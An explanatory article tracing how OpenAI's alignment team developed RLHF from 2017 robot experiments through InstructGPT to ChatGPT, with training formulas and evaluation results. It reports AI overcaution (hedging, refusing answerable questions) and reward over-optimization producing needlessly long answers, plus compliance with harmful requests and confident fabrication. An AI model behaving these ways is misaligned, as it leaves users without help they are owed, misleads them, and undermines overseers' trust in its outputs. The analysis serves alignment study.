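# From InstructGPT to ChatGPT: how OpenAI's alignment research became a product

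## The alignment team and its route from research to product, 2017–2022

ChatGPT is a conversational AI system that answers questions and requests. The San Francisco AI company OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) offered it as a free research preview and called it "a sibling model to InstructGPT", a set of language models that the company's alignment team had published early that year. Alignment means making an AI system act as people intend, and researchers with that aim had been developing the training method behind both systems since 2017.

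The word "sibling" describes ChatGPT's relationship to InstructGPT fairly accurately, because OpenAI applied the same training procedure to two different starting models. InstructGPT began as GPT-3, the company's 2020 large language model, while ChatGPT began as a model from the later GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. For ChatGPT, people also wrote whole conversations, which OpenAI mixed with the human-written examples from InstructGPT.

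### Why GPT-3 did not follow instructions

GPT-3 is a base model, which means it was trained on an enormous body of text only to predict the next piece. A model that does this well learns a great deal about the world, but it produces a likely continuation of whatever text it receives, even when that text is an instruction. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that GPT-3 learned to predict the next word on the internet "rather than to safely perform the language task that the user wants".

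In the standard illustration, OpenAI gave GPT-3 the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 responded with more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. This was a reasonable guess at how the text might continue, since the prompt could easily come from a list of exercises, but it was useless to the person who typed it. InstructGPT answered the same prompt with an explanation that began "People went to the moon."

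GPT-3 could often do such tasks if the user wrote the prompt skilfully, for instance by putting a few worked examples before the question. The difficulty came from its training objective, which was to predict the next word. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022) that this is a long way from carrying out a user's task safely and well. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the objective "misaligned" for the same reason and attributed made-up facts, toxic text and ignored instructions to it.

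The team's remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Paid contractors called labelers first write example answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate these examples. Labelers then compare the model's own answers and mark the ones they prefer. The researchers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how well a labeler would like an answer. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model stands in for the labelers at this stage and can score far more answers than they could read. Because labelers only have to recognize which answers are better, nobody has to write down what makes an answer good, which would be hopeless for most requests.

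### What an alignment team wanted with it

RLHF makes a language model easier to use, which gives a company selling one an obvious reason to want it, but the people who developed it at OpenAI were working on alignment. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) explained why he worked on the method there from 2017 to 2020. His reasoning started from a view he had held since 2015, that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then train it to take the actions they rate highly.

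He did not expect the simple version to be enough, because consequences are hard to judge and a system could behave well while people could correct it, then cause harm too fast for anyone to respond. He placed his hopes in more elaborate schemes. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving them to AI assistants, and the next model learns from the combined result. In debate, AI models argue for and against an answer before a human judge, who may be able to follow the argument without being able to find the answer alone. Both are attempts at what researchers now call scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided.

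In all of these schemes, as in RLHF, a model has to learn from judgments that are slow and expensive to collect. According to Christiano, most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought this was impractical, so they took little interest in the deeper problems that came after it. Building RLHF would show whether they were right and supply a working version of the first stage that any amplification system would need.

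Papers from the time support Christiano's account, though he wrote it in January 2023, in reply to critics who held that RLHF had done harm, and hindsight could have shaped it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) gave as one reason for moving to language that an AI system might need to explain itself to its human judge to get more accurate supervision, and cited the debate and amplification proposals. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) said that a bad summary is low-risk and easy to spot, but that the mistakes of more powerful systems would probably be subtler and more dangerous. It presented summarization as practice for that situation.

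### From simulated robots to summaries

When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered a cautious first experiment with a program in place of the human judge. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. The resulting project was a collaboration with DeepMind, where Leike then worked. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. They trained a reward model on the answers, then used it to train the agent.

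People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the tasks. In the best-known result, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human choices, although the researchers saw no clear way to write a scoring rule that would produce one. This was good evidence against the charge that the method was impractical, at least for behavior that a non-expert can judge in a few seconds of video.

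Christiano wanted to move to language immediately. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, helped him build a prototype on an older type of neural network, but the results looked too weak to justify scaling up. Christiano had planned to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and an early amplification system by the end of that year. He later judged both estimates too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half. Geoffrey Irving, who joined in mid-2017, pushed the work forward. He wanted to begin with RLHF and go beyond it through debate, and he was more convinced than Christiano that language models were the place to do it. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to do this.

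That team's first RLHF project was the 2019 paper, which used a version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. The method needed little data for simple changes of style. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. It worked less well for summarization, where after 60,000 comparisons the models had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, which would have rewarded the models for copying.

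Irving left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team, by then called Reflection. Its 2020 summarization paper was largely an effort to fix the earlier project's problems. The researchers trained the labelers closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and tracked how often the labelers agreed with them. Labelers and researchers made the same choice in 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another in 73%. The team also moved to larger models built like GPT-3. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, beat the human-written reference summaries in 61% of comparisons after training on human feedback. A model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries beat them in 43%. Longer summaries account for some of the advantage, but most of it remained for the largest model when Stiennon and colleagues controlled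 for length.

With this paper, the research became something OpenAI could sell. Christiano later described the paper as polishing the result until it seemed ready for production.

### Into the product

Some members of the team began applying the method to the models OpenAI offered its customers. Ryan Lowe, who had co-written the summarization paper, came to lead this effort, which became a separate team. The rest of the group kept working toward the original goal, studying simple cases in which people need an AI system's help to judge the work. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike, who had come from DeepMind, replaced him.

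The Reflection team had meanwhile taken the name Alignment. By 2022 OpenAI distinguished between practical alignment, which meant making the models already in use behave as well as possible, and scalable alignment, the search for methods that would still work on models too capable for people to supervise directly. InstructGPT fits the first description. The two sides worked closely together, and the InstructGPT paper lists Lowe and Leike as team leads and describes the work as a joint project of the Alignment team. Roughly 30 researchers at OpenAI worked on alignment, compared with about 100 who worked on making models more capable.

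The product was the API, through which paying customers sent text to OpenAI's models from their own software. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reported that it was then the company's only commercial product. OpenAI added an early version of InstructGPT to it in January 2021. That version was trained only to imitate example answers, without the reward model, and labelers had to write many of its training prompts themselves because customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3. Customers began to write instructions once they had a model that could follow them, and the alignment researchers came to depend on the prompts that customers typed into the API's test page to train later versions.

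On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API, though customers could still choose GPT-3. In the announcement, Lowe and Leike described this as the first application of the company's alignment research to its product. The models had already been in beta testing for a year, so "first" must refer to the whole InstructGPT effort, not just that day's release. According to the announcement's footnotes, customers received updated versions of the models, which OpenAI had trained on the same human data but by a slightly different method from the one in the paper.

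Leike told Kahn that InstructGPT "will still sometimes ignore an instruction or say something toxic", and he did not present it as a solution to alignment. Its willingness to follow instructions also left it open to abuse. But labelers and test customers much preferred it to GPT-3, so it became the model OpenAI sold.

### Who built ChatGPT

The method behind ChatGPT came from the alignment team, but ChatGPT was a wider project led by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who specialized in reinforcement learning. Schulman was the first author of the 2017 paper on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in the last step of RLHF in InstructGPT. He was also one of the InstructGPT paper's 20 authors, though not one of the nine primary ones.

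Schulman came to chatbots through a different system, WebGPT, as one of the project's four leaders. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021) described a version of GPT-3 that could search the web through a text-only browser, follow links, collect quotations and write an answer with references. The training data consisted of about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the browser and 21,500 comparisons between answers. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

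WebGPT also had roots in alignment research. Nakano and colleagues credit Christiano and Beth Barnes with suggesting the project. The model's references let labelers check a claim against a quoted source, which is much easier than checking it from scratch. Nakano and colleagues also warned that a model may learn to pick whatever sources labelers will find convincing, and they suggested debate as a possible remedy.

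In a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman described how this work became ChatGPT. He said question answering "really wants to be in a chat" because people ask follow-up questions and the model sometimes ought to ask what the user means. After the first WebGPT, it was clear to his group that the next version should be conversational. They built it on GPT-3.5 and worked on it for most of 2022. At first it kept the web browser, but the model could already answer so much without it that browsing came to seem less interesting, and they de-emphasized it. Friends and family tried the system for a while before its public release.

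Chat was a secondary project for much of that year. OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort was instruction following, because the models in production were instruction-following models. GPT-4, the next large model, finished training in August 2022. The first versions that excited people inside the company had been trained to follow instructions, and for a time, Schulman said, "people forgot about chat". His group kept working on chat and eventually combined the instruction data with the chat data.

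This is Schulman's recollection, eighteen months after the event, of a project he led, but other evidence supports it. A biography at Stanford's AI institute, HAI, credits him with leading the creation of ChatGPT, although he may well have supplied the text. Christiano, who had no credit to claim, wrote in the discussion under his 2023 essay that he thought Schulman's team had built it.

The launch post's acknowledgments show how far the two groups overlapped. OpenAI lists 87 people without giving their roles. They include at least ten of the InstructGPT paper's 20 authors, among them Leike, Lowe and Long Ouyang, the paper's first author. (One of the ten, Roger Jiang, signed the paper as Xu Jiang.) Ten of WebGPT's 18 authors are also listed. Schulman's name comes first, followed by eleven others in alphabetical order of first name before the order breaks down. These twelve look like a core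 group. Only two of them, Schulman and Jacob Hilton, had signed the InstructGPT paper, and both had also led WebGPT. The list includes three of the seven Reflection team members who wrote the summarization paper (Ouyang, Lowe and Chelsea Voss), but only Leike from the six people who wrote the 2017 paper on robots and Atari games.

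## How InstructGPT was trained and what the training changed

The InstructGPT paper is the fullest public account of the method behind InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and the full 175 billion parameters. They wanted answers that were helpful, honest and harmless. Measuring honesty strictly would require comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, but nobody knew how to read a model's beliefs, so the researchers measured whether its statements were true.

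### The labelers and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 labelers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own choices. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded out of seven, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. Nineteen of those who passed later answered an anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35.

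The labelers' written instructions defined each of the three aims with examples. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer rejects the premise rather than calling the matter unclear. In borderline cases, labelers were to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

The researchers gave labelers different priorities for training and evaluation. They told labelers producing the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases, since these were, in the paper's words, "what we really care about".

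### Step one: imitating written answers

In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), GPT-3 learned to imitate answers that labelers had written. Labelers also wrote about 11,300 of the roughly 13,000 prompts in the training set, while only about 1,400 came from customers.

The researchers made 16 training passes through this set. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting example answers it had not seen, which is normally the signal to stop. But people liked its answers better when training continued. The model's accuracy at predicting labelers' answers was evidently an imperfect measure of how much labelers would like its own, so in the next two steps the researchers trained directly for what labelers liked.

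### Step two: learning to predict a ranking

To train the reward model, labelers ranked four to nine model answers to each prompt. Ranking is efficient because ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. The training set had about 33,000 prompts, four-fifths of them from customers.

The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, the score. Training adjusts it to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

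$$L(\theta)=-\operatorname{mean}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,a)-r_\theta(x,b)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ is the answer the labeler preferred and $b$ is the one the labeler liked less. Their scores are $r_\theta(x,a)$ and $r_\theta(x,b)$, where $\theta$ is the reward model's parameters. The mean is over the pairs in each ranking and then over the prompts. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability.

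Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other. Since $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler would choose that answer. The loss for this pair is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the labeler had chosen the other answer, which had a predicted chance of only 27%, the loss would have been 1.31. If the scores were equal, each answer would have a predicted chance of 50%, and the loss would be 0.69.

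The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. The researchers set it so that the labelers' example answers had an average score of zero.

OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for language models of every size, since training a 175-billion-parameter one was unstable and using it would have required much more computation in the last step. To test how well reward models predict the choices of new people, OpenAI divided the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices, against 72.4% for labelers whose judgments were in the training data. Two labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

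### Step three: writing for the reward model

The last step used about 31,000 customer prompts and no new human judgments. PPO started with a supervised version of the language model and adjusted it toward answers that the reward model scored highly. PPO discourages large updates by giving no extra credit for changing the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) by more than about 20% in the rewarded direction. Over the full run, the model generated 256,000 answers, roughly eight per prompt.

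Training made this quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\phi)=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{answers}}\Big[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{p_\phi(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\operatorname{mean}_{\text{text}}\Big[\log p_\phi(t)\Big]$$

The model in training is $p_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, and $p_0$ is the supervised model it started from. Each gives a probability $p(y\mid x)$ of writing answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The first mean is over answers the model in training has just written, and the second is over passages $t$ from the text on which OpenAI first trained GPT-3. The numbers $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weights of the two terms that follow the score.

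The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty, which grows as an answer becomes more probable under the new model than it was under the supervised one. It is meant to prevent over-optimization, in which the model finds answers that the reward model scores highly but people do not like. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02. If an answer scores 1.7 and its drift, the logarithm in the formula, is 10, its reward is 1.7 − 0.02 × 10 = 1.5. If another answer scores 2.0 but its drift is 40, its reward is 2.0 − 0.02 × 40 = 1.2, so training favors the first answer despite its lower score. A drift of 10 makes the whole answer about 22,000 times as probable as before, which over 100 tokens is an average increase of about 10% per token.

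People rated the answers highest when the penalty coefficient $\beta$ was 0.01 to 0.02. They rated them poorly when there was no penalty or when it was a hundred times stronger.

### The alignment tax

With $\gamma$ set to zero, the objective contains only the score and the penalty. Models trained this way pleased labelers but did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of language ability. The researchers worried about this drop in performance, called the alignment tax, because a high tax would give developers a reason to use unaligned models.

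They reduced it with the last term of the objective, which trained the model to predict passages from GPT-3's original training text while it was also being trained to answer customers' prompts. They used eight passages for every answer and set $\gamma$ to 27.8. The added training doubled the training time. Ouyang and colleagues use the name InstructGPT for the models trained with this step. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples.

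| Test | GPT-3 | PPO alone | PPO with original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The recovery was weaker when the prompt had no worked examples. Without them, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, PPO alone scored 13.1 and the mixed version scored only 15.2, so the abstract's phrase "minimal performance regressions" understates the loss. In tests on the smallest model, strengthening the KL penalty instead did not restore the lost scores, even with a hundredfold increase. This is probably because the penalty only measures drift in answers to customers' prompts, while the original training text covers nearly everything GPT-3 had learned.

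OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that some customers found InstructGPT's answers much less creative than those of the base models, a drawback the company had not noticed from its benchmark results.

### What improved

The main evaluation used prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. GPT-3 needs careful prompting, so to make the comparison fairer, the researchers also gave it a preamble with examples of instructions and good replies. Lowe and his colleague Diogo Almeida each spent an hour looking for the best preamble, and Almeida's won. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so on these customers' prompts, training on human feedback improved the answers more than making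 the model 100 times larger did.

The results changed little when the prompts came from customers who had been writing for GPT-3, or when the labelers had supplied no training data. The researchers also trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks phrased as instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. Academic collections lean toward tasks with checkable answers, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests. Brainstorming and open-ended writing made up about 57%.

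The evidence on truthfulness is more mixed. In tasks such as summarization, where an answer should use only the information in the prompt, GPT-3 made up facts 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. The chart in OpenAI's announcement shows a slightly lower 17% for InstructGPT, but only 8% for models that had just supervised training, in which they learned to imitate example answers. Supervised training therefore accounted for more than the whole improvement, and reinforcement learning reversed part of it, even as it produced answers that labelers liked better. Length may be part of the explanation, since a very short answer can contain few made-up facts. When the supervised models scored well on a toxicity test, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they were writing very short answers.

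The other truthfulness test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers "about twice as often as GPT-3". The results section, which relies on human ratings, is the safer guide. It describes the improvements as "small but significant" and reports that the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. A note in the acknowledgments may explain the mismatch. It credits Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the test's creators, with pointing out that the automatic scoring overstated the gains.

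To measure toxicity, the researchers gave the models the beginnings of sentences, many of them offensive, and used software to score the continuations from 0 to 1. When the prompt asked for polite and respectful language, the largest InstructGPT averaged 0.20 and GPT-3 averaged 0.23. Without that request, both averaged 0.23. When the prompt asked for "maximally biased and offensive language", InstructGPT rose to 0.40 and GPT-3 only to 0.29. This pattern suggests that training made InstructGPT better at following instructions of any kind, rather than averse to offensive text.

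InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on tests of social bias. The tests used pairs of sentences that differed in one detail, such as whether a mechanic was "he" or "she", and an unbiased model would assign both the same probability. InstructGPT's probabilities were about as uneven as GPT-3's, and more uneven when it was instructed to be respectful.

The paper also reports that InstructGPT tended to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it responded that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspected that the reward model had learned to favor hedging in general.

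### What it cost

Training the largest InstructGPT with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. The supervised version took 4.9, and training GPT-3 itself had taken 3,640. People provided about 20,000 hours of feedback, according to OpenAI, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person.

Because the extra training was so small, OpenAI suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out. This would help explain why InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code, even though over 96% of its training prompts were in English. But it sometimes replied in English to requests in other languages.

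### Whose preferences the models learned

Ouyang and colleagues avoided describing their target as human values in general. The labelers' choices directly trained the reward model, and usually only one person judged each set of answers. The researchers shaped those choices by writing the instructions and settling hard cases in a shared chat room. Customers determined which tasks the models practiced, and for most of the project those customers came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees.

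The new labelers came from the same two companies as the original labelers and did the same paid job, although they had not taken the screening test. Their agreement with the original labelers is good evidence that the models had not just learned the tastes of 40 individuals, but it is little evidence of how other users, or people affected by the answers, would judge them.

Putting helpfulness first made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. When the researchers asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of further questions, including how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave a paragraph of practical advice. GPT-3's failure to follow instructions had been an accidental safeguard, and the training removed it. The researchers called obedience to harmful requests perhaps the models' greatest limitation. They left refusals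 for later work, partly because a model might learn to refuse innocent requests too, and partly because the right threshold for refusing depends on the application.

### The models OpenAI sold

For most of 2022, OpenAI's customers were using models that it had trained in a different way. OpenAI later published an index of its API models for researchers. It has since taken the page offline, but other researchers had copied its descriptions. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists the training method for all three of the main instruction-following models, and *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) lists the same methods for the second and third.

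| Model | Starting point | Training |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | Reward model and PPO |

FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy", is supervised training on answers that people wrote and model answers that labelers scored seven out of seven. The scores are used only to choose which model answers to train on. This is presumably the "slightly different training method" in the footnote to OpenAI's January 2022 announcement. If so, "slightly" understates the change, because FeedME leaves out both the reward model and the reinforcement learning that the announcement called the "core technique".

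The distinction confused outside researchers. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrected an earlier post that treated text-davinci-002 as a product of RLHF. The descriptions do not specify which models wrote the top-scoring answers. If any of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could still have learned their behavior by imitation.

Text-davinci-003 came out days before ChatGPT. Scale, which had supplied some of the labelers, called it "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) model" in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*. The Decoder reported in *GPT-3.5* that OpenAI advertised longer texts as one of the model's improvements.

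Ye and colleagues tested these models on 21 academic datasets and found signs of an alignment tax. Text-davinci-002 beat code-davinci-002, the model it was trained from, on two of the nine types of task and did about the same or worse on the rest. In one test of sentiment toward features of laptops, with three worked examples in the prompt, code-davinci-002 scored 97% and text-davinci-002 scored 85%. Text-davinci-003, which added PPO, matched text-davinci-002 on most tasks and did worse on two. The comparison with code-davinci-002 is rough because Ye and colleagues ran it on only 100 examples per dataset. Academic tests like these also resemble little of what customers wanted.

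"InstructGPT" therefore has more than one meaning. In the paper it refers to versions of GPT-3 that went through all three steps, but people also used it for the FeedME models and for later models built on GPT-3.5. In 2023, OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would retire the text-davinci models the following January, and described the replacement as "an InstructGPT-style model, trained similarly to text-davinci-003". Of all these models, text-davinci-003 is most like ChatGPT, since both belong to the GPT-3.5 series and were trained with PPO.

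## What was changed to make ChatGPT, and what mass use showed

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in the same three steps as InstructGPT, and most of the known changes were in the data. It described the method in two paragraphs of the launch post and never published a full paper on it.

| Step | InstructGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | GPT-3 | A GPT-3.5 model |
| Examples to imitate | Answers to about 13,000 prompts | Whole conversations, plus InstructGPT's examples in dialogue form |
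| Comparisons | Rankings of four to nine answers to a prompt | Rankings of two or more replies at a random point in a conversation |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO | PPO, over several rounds |

In the first step, labelers (the post calls them "AI trainers") wrote both the user's messages and the assistant's replies. They could use suggestions from a model. OpenAI also rewrote InstructGPT's prompts and answers as dialogues so that it could mix them with the new ones.

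To collect comparisons, OpenAI had labelers chat with the bot. It then picked one of the bot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and asked labelers to rank them. The reward model thus learned to score a reply based on the conversation so far. OpenAI ran several rounds of this process, each ending with PPO.

The post does not give the number of conversations or comparisons, the model sizes or the strength of the KL penalty. It also does not mention whether OpenAI again mixed in GPT-3's original training text to limit the alignment tax. It credits RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" but reports no test results.

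The only direct comparison with InstructGPT uses a single request, which asks about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he "was very excited to be here". ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then described an imaginary visit anyway. The aim was not new, since InstructGPT's labelers already had instructions to favor answers that reject a false premise. OpenAI also chose the example, so it is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT rejected false premises.

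For MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Will Douglas Heaven interviewed four people who had worked on ChatGPT. One of them, the scientist Liam Fedus, said that the conversational data had "a big positive impact". Schulman said that ChatGPT scored about the same as earlier models on standard benchmarks but was better at inferring what people wanted, and that users could get what they wanted over several exchanges. OpenAI published no comparison with text-davinci-003, the earlier model most like ChatGPT.

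### What the labelers rewarded

Leike told Heaven that much of the feedback had the same aims as InstructGPT's, with some additions for conversation. The assistant should ask a follow-up question when a request is unclear, and make clear that it is an AI system. It should not claim an identity or abilities it lacks, and it should refuse requests for things it is not supposed to do.

Teaching the model its limits took very little data. Schulman told Patel that early versions would claim to have sent an email or offer to call an Uber. His team added about 30 examples in which the assistant explained that it could not do such things, and the model generalized this to many abilities the examples did not mention.

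The phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" came from the labelers' rankings. According to Leike, nobody explicitly put it in, but labelers ranked it highly. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said labelers had a list of criteria, such as truthfulness, but also began to prefer what they considered good practice, including not pretending to be something else. Training on those rankings would make the phrase more common. By launch, OpenAI listed it among the phrases that ChatGPT overused.

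Agarwal also said that the model "automatically learned refusal behavior" from human preferences, but OpenAI had told the labelers what to prefer. *'I can't answer that'* (Kopytoff, 2023) described guidelines dated July 2022, which OpenAI updated in December after the launch. Under these guidelines, ChatGPT was to decline requests for content that promotes hate or glorifies violence. It could argue for using more fossil fuels, but if a user asked about genocide, it was to describe the arguments of historical people and movements without making a case in its own voice.

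This was a change from InstructGPT, whose labelers had put helpfulness first when producing training data. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), OpenAI said that it met weekly with the people rating the answers to settle questions about the guidelines. It also acknowledged that ChatGPT refused some requests it should have answered and answered some it should have refused. A separate filter, the Moderation API, warned about or blocked some unsafe content.

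### Why ChatGPT made things up

The first fault OpenAI listed was that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers. Reinforcement learning had "no source of truth" to check answers against, so a false statement could score as well as a true one if labelers were unlikely to notice the mistake.

Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Ideally it would decline only questions it could not answer correctly, but a labeler who reads "I don't know" cannot tell whether the model could have answered.

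Supervised training caused trouble too, since the ideal answer depends on what the model knows and the example shows what the labeler knows. Leo Gao explained the problem in a post, *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Suppose labelers write confident answers about obscure historical figures because they know the facts or have looked them up. A model without those facts can still learn that such questions get confident answers, and it fills in the details with guesses. Gao expresses this with a standard formula:

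$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here $x$ is the answer and $h$ is information that the labeler had and the model lacks. To imitate the labeler's answers as well as possible, the model has to produce each $x$ with probability $P(x)$. This is equivalent to guessing $h$ in proportion to its probability and then writing as if the guess were known to be true. When the model has information that the labeler lacked, it can learn to answer as if it lacked that information too.

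This would help explain why supervised training had reduced made-up facts so effectively in InstructGPT's work on tasks like summarization. The prompts for those tasks contained all the information needed, so the labeler had little information that the model lacked.

Reinforcement learning could in principle help, because a model that is consistently overconfident should receive less reward. But this only works if the reward reflects the mistakes, and labelers miss some. Gao also pointed out that the KL penalty penalizes a useful change in confidence as much as any other change. In a later talk reported by The Decoder, Schulman described one type of fabrication as "pattern completion behavior", in which the model fails to express its own uncertainty.

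On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander supposed that labelers wanted answers that were helpful, true and inoffensive, and argued that when ChatGPT had no real answer, the pressure to sound helpful prevailed. As an outsider, he was guessing at the labelers' instructions. OpenAI published only the part of ChatGPT's guidelines that dealt with political and controversial topics, so it is unclear whether helpfulness still ranked above truthfulness, as it had for InstructGPT.

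OpenAI listed two other faults without giving a cause. ChatGPT might claim not to know something and then answer correctly when the user rephrased the question. It also usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant, although its training was partly meant to make it ask for clarification. This may be partly because labelers ranked single replies, while the benefit of a good clarifying question only appears in the next reply.

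### Long answers and over-optimization

ChatGPT was also wordy. OpenAI attributed this partly to the labelers, who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and partly to over-optimization. For the latter, the launch post cited *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a paper from the month before that measured how far one can push a reward model's score before the answers get worse.

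Using people for this would have been expensive, because the researchers needed a great many ratings throughout training, so they used a model instead. They chose InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices, using 90,000 of the comparisons. Finally, they used PPO to train a language model to get high scores from one of the small reward models, and checked how the gold model scored its answers.

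The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed this formula:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The distance $d$ is the square root of the average drift from the starting model, measured by the same logarithm as in the KL penalty. The number $\alpha$ reflects how much the training helps at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the small reward model's errors reduce the gain. The gain peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

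For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when $d$ is 4.5, and the gain is gone by $d = 12.2$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and nearly the same $\alpha$. If $\beta$ is 0.3, the score peaks at about 3.1 when $d$ is 10.3.

Gao and colleagues used answer length to explain how such a decline can happen. If longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, it may learn that longer is better without limit. The language model then writes answers longer than any in that data, where the rule no longer holds. In a footnote, they reported seeing this in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, where models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

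The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. It limited the drift but did not improve the gold score at any given amount of drift. The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their settings.

They expected more from repeated rounds, in which people judge the newest model's answers and the developers train a new reward model on those judgments. Under simplifying assumptions, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. OpenAI's several rounds may therefore have reduced ChatGPT's over-optimization, but they could not remove the labelers' own preference for longer answers. The experiment did not cover that problem because it treated the gold model's choices as correct by definition.

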